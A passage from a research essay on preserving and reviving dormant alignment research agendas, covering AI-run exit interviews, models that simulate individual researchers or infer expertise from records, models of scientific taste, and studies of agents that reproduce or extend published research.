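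It is also unclear how much a model's tailored follow-ups add. In Geiecke and Jaravel's interviews about what makes life meaningful, respondents wrote 142% more words than people who filled in open text boxes. Cuevas Villalba, Brown and colleagues made a stricter comparison in *Automated Interviewer or Augmented Survey?*, randomly assigning 399 people to a rule-based chatbot or to one of two chatbots with a language model. People enjoyed the model's probing more, but there was only limited evidence that they gave richer answers. Perhaps most of the benefit comes from having any conversation at all.

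An expert's satisfaction with an interview is a poor guide to what it captured. Anthropic (2025) tested a tool called Anthropic Interviewer on 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists. About 97% of participants felt the conversation captured their thoughts well, but the interviews lasted only 10 to 15 minutes, and the scientists were asked how they use AI, not how they judge research. Participants' accounts also differed from records of use. In the interviews, 65% said AI's main role was to assist them rather than do tasks for them, while an earlier analysis of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude classed 47% of tasks as assistance. Anthropic notes that the two samples may differ and that people may misdescribe their own practice. The second possibility is a good reason to have the experiment logs open during an exit interview.

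One microbiologist in the sample described a procedure for a certain bacterial strain in which each step had to start when the cells reached a specific colour. The microbiologist said that the colour differences "have to be seen to be understood" and that the instructions are seldom written down. The quotation Anthropic published shows that this knowledge exists, but a newcomer who read it still would not know the colours. The interviewer could usefully have asked for a photograph at each step. In alignment research the equivalent is often the look of a plot, which is easier to save.

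Anthropic has since used the tool to interview almost 81,000 people in 159 countries. Reviving a dormant agenda instead requires a few long conversations with a handful of people.

### Studies in which a model plays the expert

Other research has used a model in place of the expert. In *Investigating Knowledge Elicitation Automation with Large Language Models*, van den Bent, Pernisch and Schlobach interviewed two human experts on a fantasy role-playing game and put similar questions to ChatGPT. They then turned the answers into ontologies, which are formal maps of a subject's concepts and how they relate. Interviewing ChatGPT took less time and gave more structured answers. The AI-generated ontologies were more standardised but missed a lot of the information, so people did better at building them. The paper recommends using a model in place of the expert and having a human structure the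 answers.

The first half of this advice may work for a popular game that people have described at length online, but it cannot work for knowledge a departing researcher never wrote down, because the model has no source for it. The second half is relevant to anyone who turns interviews into notes for successors, but the evidence is thin. The study covered one subject and one model, and the *Semantic Web* journal rejected the paper. One reviewer objected that the reference ontology and the ontologies under test came from completely different procedures, so comparing them might not mean much.

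Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, report a figure that is easy to misread. Their interviewing agent achieved "full-knowledge recall" in 94.9% of trials. The trials took place in simulated companies of 20 to 200 employees. One employee starts out knowing everything about a data table, and facts about its columns spread through the company like an infection. The rate at which an employee passes on a fact falls with time t:

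β(t) = β₀e^(−γt)

Here β₀ is the initial rate and γ sets how fast it falls. With a high γ, knowledge stays close to its source. Once the facts have spread, the agent starts with an employee at the bottom of the hierarchy, asks about the table and updates its description. It then criticises the description and decides whether to continue or move on to a colleague the employee mentioned.

In 820 of 864 runs, the final description mentioned every column, but this was easy because the agent knew the column names from the start. The descriptions scored 0.17 out of 1 for word overlap with the originals. A model that compared the two texts rated the descriptions 4.37 out of 5 for faithfulness and 2.65 for coherence. The agent probably got much of the content right in different words, though Zuin and colleagues caution that the scores alone aren't enough to judge the quality of the texts.

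More importantly, the same small model, GPT-4o mini, played both the agent and the employees. Each simulated employee had a written description of what it knew, so the knowledge was already in words before the interview began. Real researchers forget things, assume the listener knows the basics, and may never have put the decisive point into words. The 94.9% therefore doesn't measure how much tacit knowledge an interviewer would recover from people.

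The simulation shows that an agent can piece together scattered facts by following referrals. In roughly 70% of runs, it never spoke to the employee who knew everything. This ability would help record a research agenda whose founder has no time to talk but whose former collaborators do. Zuin and colleagues have begun using the agent with real employees at Kunumi, the company several of them work for, but have reported only that early results are encouraging.

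### What a transcript preserves of a person

A newcomer could also give the transcript to a model and ask it what the researcher would say about a new idea. If the answers were reliable, they would replace some of the quick judgments that newcomers no longer get when their mentors leave.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on 1,052 American adults. A model interviewed each of them by voice for about two hours about their lives and their views on society. The participants then took a personality test and the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on politics, religion, family and work. They also played games for real money. The researchers gave each interview transcript to a model and told it to answer as that person. Accuracy is the share of survey questions on which the model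 picked the answer the person had given. Because people don't always give the same answer twice, the participants answered everything again two weeks later. The figures below come from a later revision of the paper, which used Claude Opus 5.5.

| Basis for the prediction | Survey accuracy |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Age, gender, race and other demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
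| Interview and answers to other survey questions | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interview closed 47% of the gap between the accuracy achieved with demographics and people's own consistency. It didn't need to be long, because when the researchers removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1%, preserving about three quarters of the gain.

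Research judgement differs from survey answers in several ways. People have held many of their social attitudes for years, and these attitudes are correlated, so a model can guess one from another. The survey also supplies the possible answers, while a researcher looking at an odd result has to think of the possible explanations. Accuracy here means agreement with the person, so a perfect copy of a researcher with poor judgement would score 100%.

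The results from the money games are a more direct warning, because these games come closer to real decisions and the interviews did not improve predictions of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from interviews were off by 0.28 on average, predictions from demographics by 0.27, and the sample average by 0.28. The participants' own second round differed from their first by 0.21. Park and colleagues suspect that interviews reveal the values people express but do not adequately capture how those values turn into behaviour when money or reputation is at stake.

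A follow-up study supports that suspicion. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), a model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each. The participants then answered 25 questions about everyday dilemmas with no correct answer. GPT-5 predicted 40.0% of the answers when given the full transcript and 39.2% when given nothing about the person. Guessing the most common answer was right 40.7% of the time. Among the 26 participants who answered both tailored and fixed follow-up questions, the ones the model tailored to the person led to no better predictions than the four fixed ones.

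To find the cause, the researchers had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, review the 453 wrong predictions on multiple-choice questions and check whether the transcripts contained anything that favoured the person's choice over the alternatives. In 85% of cases it found nothing. A model that read these transcripts better would therefore gain little, because the interviewer had never collected the evidence. People had talked about their fears, values and ways of coping, which helped the model guess their personality type but not what they would do. No human checked these labels, though a model from another company came to a similar result.

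Su and colleagues recommend asking how people acted in past situations with the same structure as the decisions to be predicted, but they have not shown that it works. Their fixed questions partly did this, for example by asking for a rule the person lives by and a time they broke it, and accuracy did not improve. Still, an exit interview has the advantage that it can ask about past research decisions to predict further ones in the same agenda. Their participants talked about their lives in general and then faced unrelated dilemmas.

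If the researchers have already left, a newcomer can still use interviews they gave earlier. *InterviewSim* (2026) builds on Park and colleagues' approach, using interviews from public archives. Some alignment researchers have spoken at length on podcasts, but hosts rarely ask why a guest dropped a particular experiment.

### An exit interview built on past decisions

Suppose a researcher is leaving a research agenda on probes, small classifiers that use the activity inside a language model to try to detect when it is deceiving someone. She has an hour for an interview with a model that has read her papers, code and experiment log, and has picked out two decisions that none of them explains.

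The log shows that in March the expert began training probes on a model playing a bluffing game and stopped after nine days. When the interviewer asks why, she says that it didn't look promising and the probe wasn't picking up the real thing. Her answer is true, but a newcomer can't use it because it leaves out what "the real thing" would have looked like.

The interviewer asks which number she looked at last, and how high it would have had to be for her to continue for another week. She checks the log. The probe was right 94% of the time on the game she had trained it on, but only 55% on a second game with different wording, where guessing would give 50%. She would have continued at 70%. She believes the probe had learned to spot the word "bluff", which the instructions contained only when the model held a weak hand. The interviewer then asks a hypothetical question, as in the last step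 of the critical decision method: what would she have done if the word had not been there? She says she would have continued. Rewriting the instructions would have taken two days, but a deadline came up and she never went back. The newcomer now knows that the experiment was unfinished and that rewriting the instructions is the first thing to try.

The other decision was to leave a result from May out of the paper. A probe had reached 97% accuracy on a new dataset, and she first says that this looked too good to be true. The interviewer asks what she checked. She had plotted the probe's accuracy at each layer of the network, the successive stages of its processing, and found that it already reached 96% at the first layer. At that point the network has done little more than register the words, so the probe was probably relying on the wording. She would have believed a curve that started near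 50% and climbed in the middle layers. The interviewer asks whether high accuracy at the first layer has ever turned out to be fine. She says it has, with a probe that detected which language a text was in. She therefore distrusts high first-layer accuracy only when the wording should not give away the property being probed.

None of these follow-ups suggests an explanation. If the interviewer had asked whether the probe was just detecting the wording, she might have agreed because it sounded plausible, and the transcript would then contain the model's guess under her name. Her own explanations may be unreliable too. The 94% and the 55% can be confirmed from the log, but the 70% threshold cannot, and she may have made it up on the spot. Cho and colleagues found that a model could explain experts' behaviour better than the experts could. The notes for successors should therefore mark which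 statements are supported by the log.

An hour of questioning won't reveal why she thought a bluffing game was worth trying, or why her colleagues agreed. Cervera concedes a similar limit for Expert Mind, which records individuals but doesn't model the knowledge that emerges when a team works together. It may help to ask two former collaborators about the same decision and record where they disagree.

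The agenda's own records can be used to test the interview. Suppose the interviewer does not ask about 20 of the researcher's decisions to continue or drop an experiment. Newcomers then predict what she decided, half of them using only the archive and half using the transcript as well. Following Su and colleagues, the test should include a baseline that always guesses the most common answer. This may be hard to beat, since always guessing "dropped" would score 70% if she dropped 14 of the 20 experiments. One researcher also gives too little data, because a score near 70% on 20 decisions has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. With ten researchers and 200 decisions, the standard error would fall to about 3 points, but the interviews would take ten hours.

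## Inferring what experts know from what they wrote and did

An interview can collect only what an expert can put into words. A model could instead infer the expert's reasoning from their replies to beginners, comments on drafts and choices between ideas. An agenda's archive may still hold many such records from researchers who have left, and reading them takes none of the researchers' time. Cho and colleagues compared this approach with interviews on a single task, the arithmetic tutoring mentioned earlier.

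### Tutors' replies and tutors' explanations

The tutoring records came from Wang and colleagues, who in 2024 published 700 exchanges between tutors and pupils in the first to fifth grades. Each exchange ends with a pupil's mistake and comes with two replies, one that a novice tutor sent at the time and one that an expert teacher wrote later. In one exchange, the pupil has to work out how many cookies Mike has left after eating three of his four, and answers ten. The novice called this a good try and awarded a point. The expert suggested drawing the four cookies and erasing the ones Mike eats.

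Wang and colleagues had also interviewed four expert tutors, using cognitive task analysis, and condensed their answers into three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind the strategy. Each step has a list of options, and those for strategy include giving a hint, simplifying the question and encouraging the student.

Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the exchanges to GPT-4o, as many as its context window would hold, and asked it to extract the expert teachers' thinking process. One representative version has eight steps. The tutor identifies the mistake, acknowledges the pupil's effort, explains the concept, asks probing questions, gives an example, invites another attempt, checks understanding and ends with encouragement. For comparison, they also had GPT-4o write steps without seeing any exchanges, and write exactly three steps from the exchanges.

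In the first study, GPT-4o used each set of steps to respond to 122 mistakes it had not seen. It also scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and how human they sounded. The average score was 0.47 points higher with the experts' own account than without guidance, and 0.72 points higher with the steps inferred from the records.

Replies written with the inferred steps even scored 0.68 points higher than the expert teachers' replies. However, the scale is a poor measure of the teachers' expertise, because GPT-4o without any guidance scored only 0.04 points below them.

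The second study comes closer to reviving expert knowledge, because people had to use the guidance. Cho and colleagues recruited adults who had never tutored mathematics, showed most of them one of the sets of steps, and asked each to respond to five mistakes. Each group had 85 to 99 people after exclusions. The expert-novice gap is the expert's score for a mistake minus the novice's, averaged over usefulness and caring.

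| Guidance the novices received | Expert-novice gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.126 to 1.561 |
| Steps GPT-4o wrote without records | 0.482 | −0.242 to 1.207 |
| Steps inferred from records, exactly three | 0.463 | −0.253 to 1.180 |
| Experts' own account, from interviews | 0.429 | −0.277 to 1.134 |
| Steps inferred from records, any number | −0.088 | −0.784 to 0.607 |

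Novices with the freely inferred steps scored about as high as the experts, and 0.517 points higher than the group with the experts' own account, a statistically significant difference. However, the interval around the −0.088 difference between these novices and the experts is wide, and Cho and colleagues point out that the result does not establish that the two groups were equally good. The comparison with no guidance is also slightly unfair, because only people who had received steps could fail a check on whether they had read them. This is presumably why the guided groups lost 6 to 15 of their 100 members and the unguided group lost one.

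### What the inferred steps added

Most of the gain was in tone. The gap in caring was 0.818 points smaller with the inferred steps than with the experts' account, while the difference in usefulness was not significant. The overall gap averages the two, so usefulness improved by only about 0.2 points. Around 60% of the replies written with the inferred steps opened with a phrase like "Good try", compared with around 40% of those written with the steps GPT-4o had produced without records.

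The experts' account lists encouragement as only one of ten strategies, but the steps GPT-4o generated from their replies to pupils put it second and instruct tutors to begin their reply with it. Studying behaviour helps because experts may leave out or play down a habit that seems obvious to them, another case of Collins's mismatched saliences, but the habit still shows in their replies.

However, praise is easy to copy, and advice about it is easy to find. Cho and colleagues also tested replacing the inferred steps with general tips on correcting students, taken from two American college websites. GPT-4o's replies scored about as well overall with these tips. Replies based on the inferred steps scored 0.40 and 0.60 points higher on usefulness than those based on the two sets of tips, but one set of tips scored higher on caring. So GPT-4o probably got something specific to teaching arithmetic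 from the records, but the evidence comes from the model's own replies, and Cho and colleagues did not give the tips to novices.

The form of the guidance also mattered. When GPT-4o read the same exchanges but had to write exactly three steps, novices did no better than with the experts' three steps. The main comparison therefore varies both the format (a list of concrete instructions or a short classification scheme) and the source (behaviour or interviews). A fairer comparison would ask an editor to turn the interviews into eight instructions of the same kind. However, the longer format alone does not explain the result, because the nine steps GPT-4o wrote without records left a gap of 0.482.

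To check the scoring, eight people who had tutored mathematics rated 40 replies without knowing where they came from. Their rankings agreed well with GPT-4o's on caring (a correlation of 0.79) but only moderately on usefulness (0.54). The scores are therefore less reliable on usefulness, although usefulness matters more for a revival. Scoring by Grok 4 Fast, another company's model, gave a similar pattern, but the two models may share preferences. No pupil answered any of the new replies, so it is unknown which would have taught more arithmetic.

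The results also differed with the number of exchanges and the model used. Steps inferred from one to three exchanges led to replies that were better than the novice tutors' but varied in quality and scored near or below the experts'. With many more exchanges, scores levelled off above the experts'. When Cho and colleagues repeated the first study with Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model from 2024, replies guided by the inferred steps were no better than replies written without guidance.

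### Why research decisions are harder to learn from

A tutoring reply is short, and an experienced teacher can judge it on the spot, but it may take months to tell whether a research decision was good. If the decision was to drop an experiment, nobody may ever find out, because the experiment is never run. A model that infers rules from such decisions will learn the researcher's habits, including the bad ones, and a scorer who only reads the text will reward habits that sound sensible.

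The situation behind a decision is also harder to recover. Even in the tutoring data, only 122 of the 280 test exchanges contained enough to identify the original problem, and Cho and colleagues had to set the rest aside. A research log might record that someone switched datasets in April but not why, because the reason was a remark at lunch or a plot nobody saved.

There are also fewer examples of research decisions, and they are less alike. GPT-4o had 320 cases of one kind of event, a child making a mistake in arithmetic, whereas a researcher might decide whether to continue with a project 20 times in two years, each time for different reasons. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that tutors' behaviour is relatively easy to observe and well structured, and they suggest testing the method in fields where behaviour is less so.

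Some research skills, such as interpreting a single result, are closer to tutoring, and Nanda expects feedback on that skill within hours. If a mentor has commented on a hundred plots, a model could look for what she checks first, and a newcomer could soon find out whether checking it helps. If she has made only three decisions to change direction, the model has far less to learn from. Inference from records therefore looks most promising for rebuilding old results and least promising for the judgement that probably takes longest to regain.

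### The model of Daniel Dennett

In earlier work, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023, *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*) further trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by the philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett, most of his philosophical work. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and to the model, and collected four answers per question from the model without picking the best ones. Then they asked 425 people to find Dennett's answer among the five.

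The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had expected 80%. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* also reports that readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while ordinary participants were close to chance.

One question was whether people could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Eleven of the 25 experts chose an answer from the model, which said that some existing robots already have them. Five chose Dennett's real answer, which denied that today's smart machines have beliefs. Eric Schwitzgebel defends the experts in a later blog post, *DigiDan's "Mistake"* (2025). For most of his career, Dennett had argued that something has beliefs if ascribing beliefs to it is an effective way to predict what it does, and he counted chess machines. He became much more sceptical about AI late in life,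 but only a small part of his writing reflects this, so the model had given the view that most of the corpus supports.

The experts were judging whether an answer sounded like what Dennett had written before, so an answer could pass even if it was false or he no longer believed it. A plausible answer is therefore not evidence of new judgement. A research agenda advances when someone reaches a conclusion that is not already in its archive, but such a conclusion looks like a mistake on this test. Similarly, a model trained mainly on Nanda's older papers might well recommend more work on the tiny networks he has since grown pessimistic about.

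A reader of the post suggested giving recent writings more weight. Schwitzgebel said this should be possible but warned that relying heavily on a small body of text can make the results strange or unstable. Few alignment researchers will write as much as Dennett, who left 15 books.

Schwitzgebel's student Bhavya Sharma, who built a replica of him called e-Schwitz, describes a trade-off between fidelity and novelty. A perfectly faithful replica can only quote the thinker, while a very inventive one produces random or generic ideas unlike the thinker's. Someone reviving an agenda would want an inventive replica, since the quotes are already in the archive. But making a replica more inventive does not make it better at telling which of its new ideas are good.

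### Later attempts to model a researcher's taste

Newer systems are designed to track how a person's views change. *MirrorMind* (2025) describes models of individual scientists that use summaries of their publications. A language model writes a summary for each period and notes how the scientist's interests shifted. To answer a question, the system first finds the relevant period and then searches for passages that fit it. This method could have helped with Dennett if his late doubts had made it into a summary.

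The test of the system covered 200 scientists with 30 to 60 publications each. One task was to pick the paper a scientist wrote next from ten candidates. Qwen3-14B was right 49% of the time with the memory system and 37% without any memory. GPT-4o mini was right 52% of the time with it and 42% without. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, so much of the models' success did not depend on the memory. Scientists often stay with a topic, which probably makes the task easier. A correct prediction also doesn't show that the paper was a good idea, and the scientist's choice may have had more to do with a grant than with taste.

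Ratings are a more direct record of taste than publications. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) asked two PhD researchers to rate 2,000 research ideas each, from −2 to 2. It trained a separate reward model to predict each researcher's ratings, then used those predictions to train a small language model to propose ideas that the researcher would like. Before scoring a proposal, the system rewrites it in neutral language so that persuasive wording does not raise its score.

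When given two ideas that answered the same request, a reward model trained on one researcher's ratings picked the idea that researcher had rated higher 77% of the time, and the other researcher's model did so 80% of the time. A reward model trained on the other researcher's ratings did so about 75% of the time in both cases. One trained on ratings by Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, did so 54% and 46% of the time, which is about chance. Most of what the models learned from the two researchers was therefore common to both and absent from Haiku's ratings. If this holds more widely, a former colleague's ratings could partly replace those of a researcher who cannot be reached, but a general-purpose model's ratings could not. However, the result comes from only two people, and the ideas they rated ranged from physics to the humanities, so they must often have been rating work outside their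 own fields.

The generated ideas are less convincing than the predictions. One researcher preferred the generated ideas to those from GPT-4.1, an older model, in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the other did in 17. Choosing at random would give 19 or more about one time in ten. Rating the ideas is also slow, since a departing researcher who spent a minute on each would need 33 hours to rate 2,000.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, need only 15 comparisons per researcher. A model first scores each research proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and importance. For a pair of proposals A and B, the system then computes

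U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

where each x is A's score minus B's on one criterion and each w is the weight a researcher gives it. A positive U means that the researcher should prefer A. Suppose that A is two points more novel than B and three points less general, and that they are equal otherwise. With a weight of 1 on novelty and 0.5 on generality, U is 0.5 and A wins. With the two weights swapped, U is −2 and B wins. The same assessment of the proposals thus leads to opposite choices. The system starts from weights fitted to many people's preferences and adjusts them to the individual. It can add rules for special cases, but keeps a rule only if it improves predictions for comparisons left out of the fitting.

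Fan and colleagues worked with seven researchers in quantum algorithms and report that 15 comparisons were enough to capture sharply different tastes. A researcher leaving an alignment agenda could probably make that many in an hour or two. The method depends on the criteria covering what matters to her. If she distrusts a proposal because its dataset gives the answer away, weights on novelty and generality will not express that, although a rule for special cases might.

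Their method can also deal with late feedback. During training, one model receives information that emerged after a proposal was written, such as results, citations and follow-up work. It uses this to identify why a second model misjudged the proposal and to revise that model's scoring guide. A high score for novelty, for example, may have rested on claims that the proposal never supported. The second model receives only what was available at the time. A dormant agenda is well suited to this method because the archive contains both its early plans and its later results. However, the model may already have learned those results in its original training, and Fan and colleagues say they do not control for this.

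Other researchers model the taste of a whole field. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong and colleagues (2026) train a model on citations to judge which research ideas will have more impact, and report that it also works for later papers and for fields it was not trained on. Citations could mislead such a model about a dormant agenda. Papers gather few citations when nobody is working on their subject, so the model may rate an idea low because people left the agenda, even if they were wrong to leave.

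*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals from language-model agents with what human researchers went on to publish in 2026. The agents could search earlier papers in the field, but their choices fell well short of matching the human ones, even with up to 17 times as many agents. Richer context about the field mainly changed how widely their proposals spread and had much less effect on how closely they followed human research. This is discouraging for the plan to give a model an agenda's archive and ask it what to do next. However, the comparison treats published work as the standard, so a good idea that nobody pursued counts against the agents, and finding such ideas is the purpose of a revival.

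Some systems offer mentoring without imitating a particular mentor. *METIS* (Kumar, Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes an assistant that guides undergraduates from an idea to a paper, using literature search, curated guidelines and checks on method. Language models acting as judges preferred its advice to Claude Sonnet 4.5's in 71% of cases and to GPT-5's in 54%. Most of the gain came in the stages where advice could draw on documents. Some of the models judged from the viewpoint of an imagined student, but no real students were assessed, so the scores do not show whether anyone's research judgement improved.

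### Comparable records in alignment

Alignment has records that resemble the tutoring data, and forum replies are the easiest to get. On LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, experienced researchers answer newcomers' posts publicly, usually under a stable name, so a model can collect one person's objections over several years. The replies are selective, because people tend to answer posts that interest or annoy them. If a researcher ignored a post, it might have been too weak to discuss, or she might never have seen it.

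Conference reviews are more systematic, since reviewers have to assess every paper they are assigned. Fan and colleagues point to OpenReview, the website where ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews. But the reviewers are anonymous, so nobody can gather the reviews a particular alignment researcher has written unless she supplies them. Reviewers also assess finished papers, after the researchers have made most of the decisions a newcomer has to learn about.

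Mentor feedback is the closest match to the tutoring collection, because a mentor's comments on a project plan also put a beginner's attempt next to an expert's correction. The comments come early enough to address the choice of question and experiment. Most of this feedback is probably in shared documents, chat channels and call notes, which belong to the mentors, the newcomers and the organisations they work for. Programmes such as MATS are well placed to ask for it because they work with mentors and newcomers, who would both have to agree. The comments may discuss unpublished ideas and a young researcher's weaknesses. Gu and colleagues train a model small enough to run locally, partly because researchers may not want to send unpublished ideas to an outside company.

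Fan and colleagues also mention TASTE, a benchmark built from experts' choices between pairs of AI safety research proposals. These choices are easier to share than private feedback because somebody collects them for that purpose. They record which proposal an expert preferred but not the reason, which mentors often give in their comments.

Anyone who collects old feedback should also record what happened next. Suppose a mentor warned against 60 experiments over several years. The newcomers ran 40 of them anyway, and 26 failed. A model that reproduced her warnings perfectly would have been right on 65% of those 40 experiments, and reading the 14 wrong warnings may show when to ignore her. The other 20 experiments have no outcome because the newcomers took her advice. Some of them may now be cheap enough for an agent to run.

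## Agents that take up research without its authors

Anyone who inherits a codebase without its authors lacks what software developers call context. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as information that experienced employees use but that is missing from the task description and unknown to most outside experts. For example, someone who maintains a piece of software may remember its earlier bugs and guess at once where a new one comes from.

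### What context is worth

Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tested the value of context on one of METR's own code repositories. They made six tasks from five issues (requests for a fix or a change) by splitting one issue in two. Maintainers did all six, and outside contractors have recorded times for four. Maintainers then graded the contractors' code. A grade of 1 meant the team could use the code as it stood, 0.75 meant they could use it despite small flaws, and 0.25 meant it needed minor changes first.

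| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra minutes | Contractor's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plotting step that stops with a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 | 1 |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 93 | 0.25 |
| One half of the split issue (contractor did a slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 | 1 |
| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 | 0.75 |

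METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, but these contractors still took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers.

These ratios probably exaggerate how much slower a newcomer to an old codebase would be over several months. The extra time varied much less than the ratios, from 64 to 93 minutes, which suggests that finding one's way around takes a fixed amount of time. A newcomer who stays with the code would spend most of that time only once. The longest task, which took a maintainer almost four hours, could have tested this, but it has no contractor time. There are also only four comparisons, all on one repository. On the other hand, METR's code was in current use, while a dormant agenda's code may depend on software that no longer installs.

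Some of the knowledge the contractors lacked is easy to supply. For example, they asked what DVC was (a program for keeping track of versions of data) and what bootstrapping meant (a way of estimating uncertainty by resampling). The models that attempted the same tasks, all from 2024, knew the tools but struggled with the larger context of the codebase. In about 30 attempts, none managed to write the comments in the ten files. A newcomer and a model might therefore help each other, but Kwa and colleagues did not test them together.

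Contractors and maintainers also graded solutions. The maintainers' grades agreed closely, with correlations of 88 to 91%, while the contractors' correlations were 50 to 60%. The maintainers evidently shared a standard for finished work that the contractors had not picked up. In a research agenda, the equivalent would be a shared standard for what counts as a result.

### Rebuilding results from a paper

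An agent that revives an agenda may have to rebuild results whose code is lost. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests this on 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. The agent gets each paper and has to write all the code without looking at the original code. One of the papers, which concerns alignment directly, examines how DPO, a method for training a model on people's preferences, affects toxic output.

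For each paper, Starace and colleagues worked with one of the paper's authors to write a rubric that breaks the replication into ever smaller requirements. The rubrics contain 8,316 requirements at the lowest level. Some are met if the agent wrote the code for a step, others if the code ran, and the rest if the results match the paper. To check the last two kinds, the testers run the agent's code on a fresh machine. A language model then marks each requirement as met or not, and the score for each larger part is the weighted average of the scores below it. Suppose a paper makes two contributions with weights of 3 and 1, and an agent meets half of the requirements for the first and all of those for the second. Its score is (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 4, or 62.5%.

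The agent cannot see the rubric, so it has to infer from the paper what matters. But it also receives a page of clarifications from the authors, because the papers leave some requirements unspecified. The benchmark thus measures what agents can do with a paper and a little help from its authors, whereas newcomers to a dormant agenda would often have the old code but nobody to clarify it.

When PaperBench appeared in April 2025, the best agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On a subset of three papers, people with machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, and OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. A cheaper version of the test checks only whether the agent wrote the right code, and o1 scored 43.4% on it. Scores on the two versions correlate only weakly, so code that looks right is weak evidence that an agent has reproduced a result.

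These scores are from 2024 models. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report that agents are now far better than they were two years ago at reproducing published studies from the original code and data. They cite more recent work by several of their group on CORE-Bench, a benchmark that tests this ability. This test is more relevant to an agenda that kept its code, and the improvement suggests that rebuilding old results is becoming the easy part of a revival.

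### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents can go beyond published results by giving them the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agents cannot look up the findings, and the people who spent months on each question can judge the answers.

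One question was about alignment and came from a team that included David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute. Training a language model to be more cheerful, for example, changes its weights, and the change can be seen as a direction in the space of possible weights. The agent had to find out whether a model's personality breaks down into such directions, whether researchers can combine them, and whether they affect behaviour that nobody trained for.

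The other question came from a team that included Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, and concerns prior-fitted networks. These networks read labelled examples and then make predictions about tables of data, such as patient records, without further training. They become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the examples. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off only when accuracy drops and that uses a property specific to these networks.

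Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented graphics processors and open access to the web. The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. In one run, a replication seemed to overturn the main finding until the agent rechecked the statistics and found an error. People stepped in three times, to patch a bug in the software that ran the agents, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for more readable papers. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve of their co-authors. Nine of the eleven who answered the relevant question expected an agent to get stuck on errors it could not resolve, but neither agent did.

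Africa and Nguyen reviewed the papers as they would for a conference, on a scale from 1 to 6. Africa gave his a 2 (reject) and Nguyen gave his a 1 (strong reject). Their reviews contain three kinds of objection.

| | Personality paper | Tabular-data paper |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | Missed the purpose of the original work, which was to give later training a space to search | Tried internal signals that Nguyen already knew from experience do not work |
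| Poor execution | No plots of results in the main text; dense, hedged prose; little detail on how model judges scored the outputs | Two conflicting descriptions of the recommended alarm; rewrote a rival method whose code was public |
| Poor judgement | Five hand-picked traits; small home-made training sets; a measure based on word lists that may be circular | Concluded from a few failed signals that no signal could work; relied mostly on artificial changes to the data |

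A better archive would plainly fix only the problem in the first row. Nguyen could have listed the failed signals in a few minutes, and Africa could have stated his team's purpose in a sentence. In Collins's terms this is relational knowledge, and an exit interview might have captured it. But having it would not have saved the agents much time. The agent on tabular data considered six approaches and gave up on all of them within its first 14 hours, then never changed its approach again in the more than 100 hours it had left.

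Better execution would not have got the papers accepted either. Both exceeded the conference's nine-page limit and would have been rejected without review, but an editor could have cut them to length in an afternoon. Nguyen wrote that even a wider set of experiments on real data would not raise his score unless the paper presented a new detection method.

Failures in the judgement row caused most of the problems. The agent studying personality planned at least 36 hours of exploration, but after five hours it found some basic positive results with its first method and dropped the other two it had meant to try. Both agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that Africa and Nguyen later made. One reviewer called the traits "hand-picked". In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but did not choose better traits or data. Like Naur's group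 B, they had the relevant information but did not see what they needed to do about it. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

Still, each agent found something of interest. The agent working on personality trained a model to imitate only the style of misaligned answers and found that this did not make it misbehave in general. Africa called this finding significant because it goes against what researchers would expect from work on emergent misalignment. Both reviewers also said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, but the agents could not work out what to do when those ideas failed.

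Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular-data experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own software for running agents, in case their setup had caused the failure. This agent did find a dataset with a real change in it, but otherwise it failed in much the same way, with experiments too small to support a conclusion and no new contribution. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. The researchers did not repeat the personality experiment.

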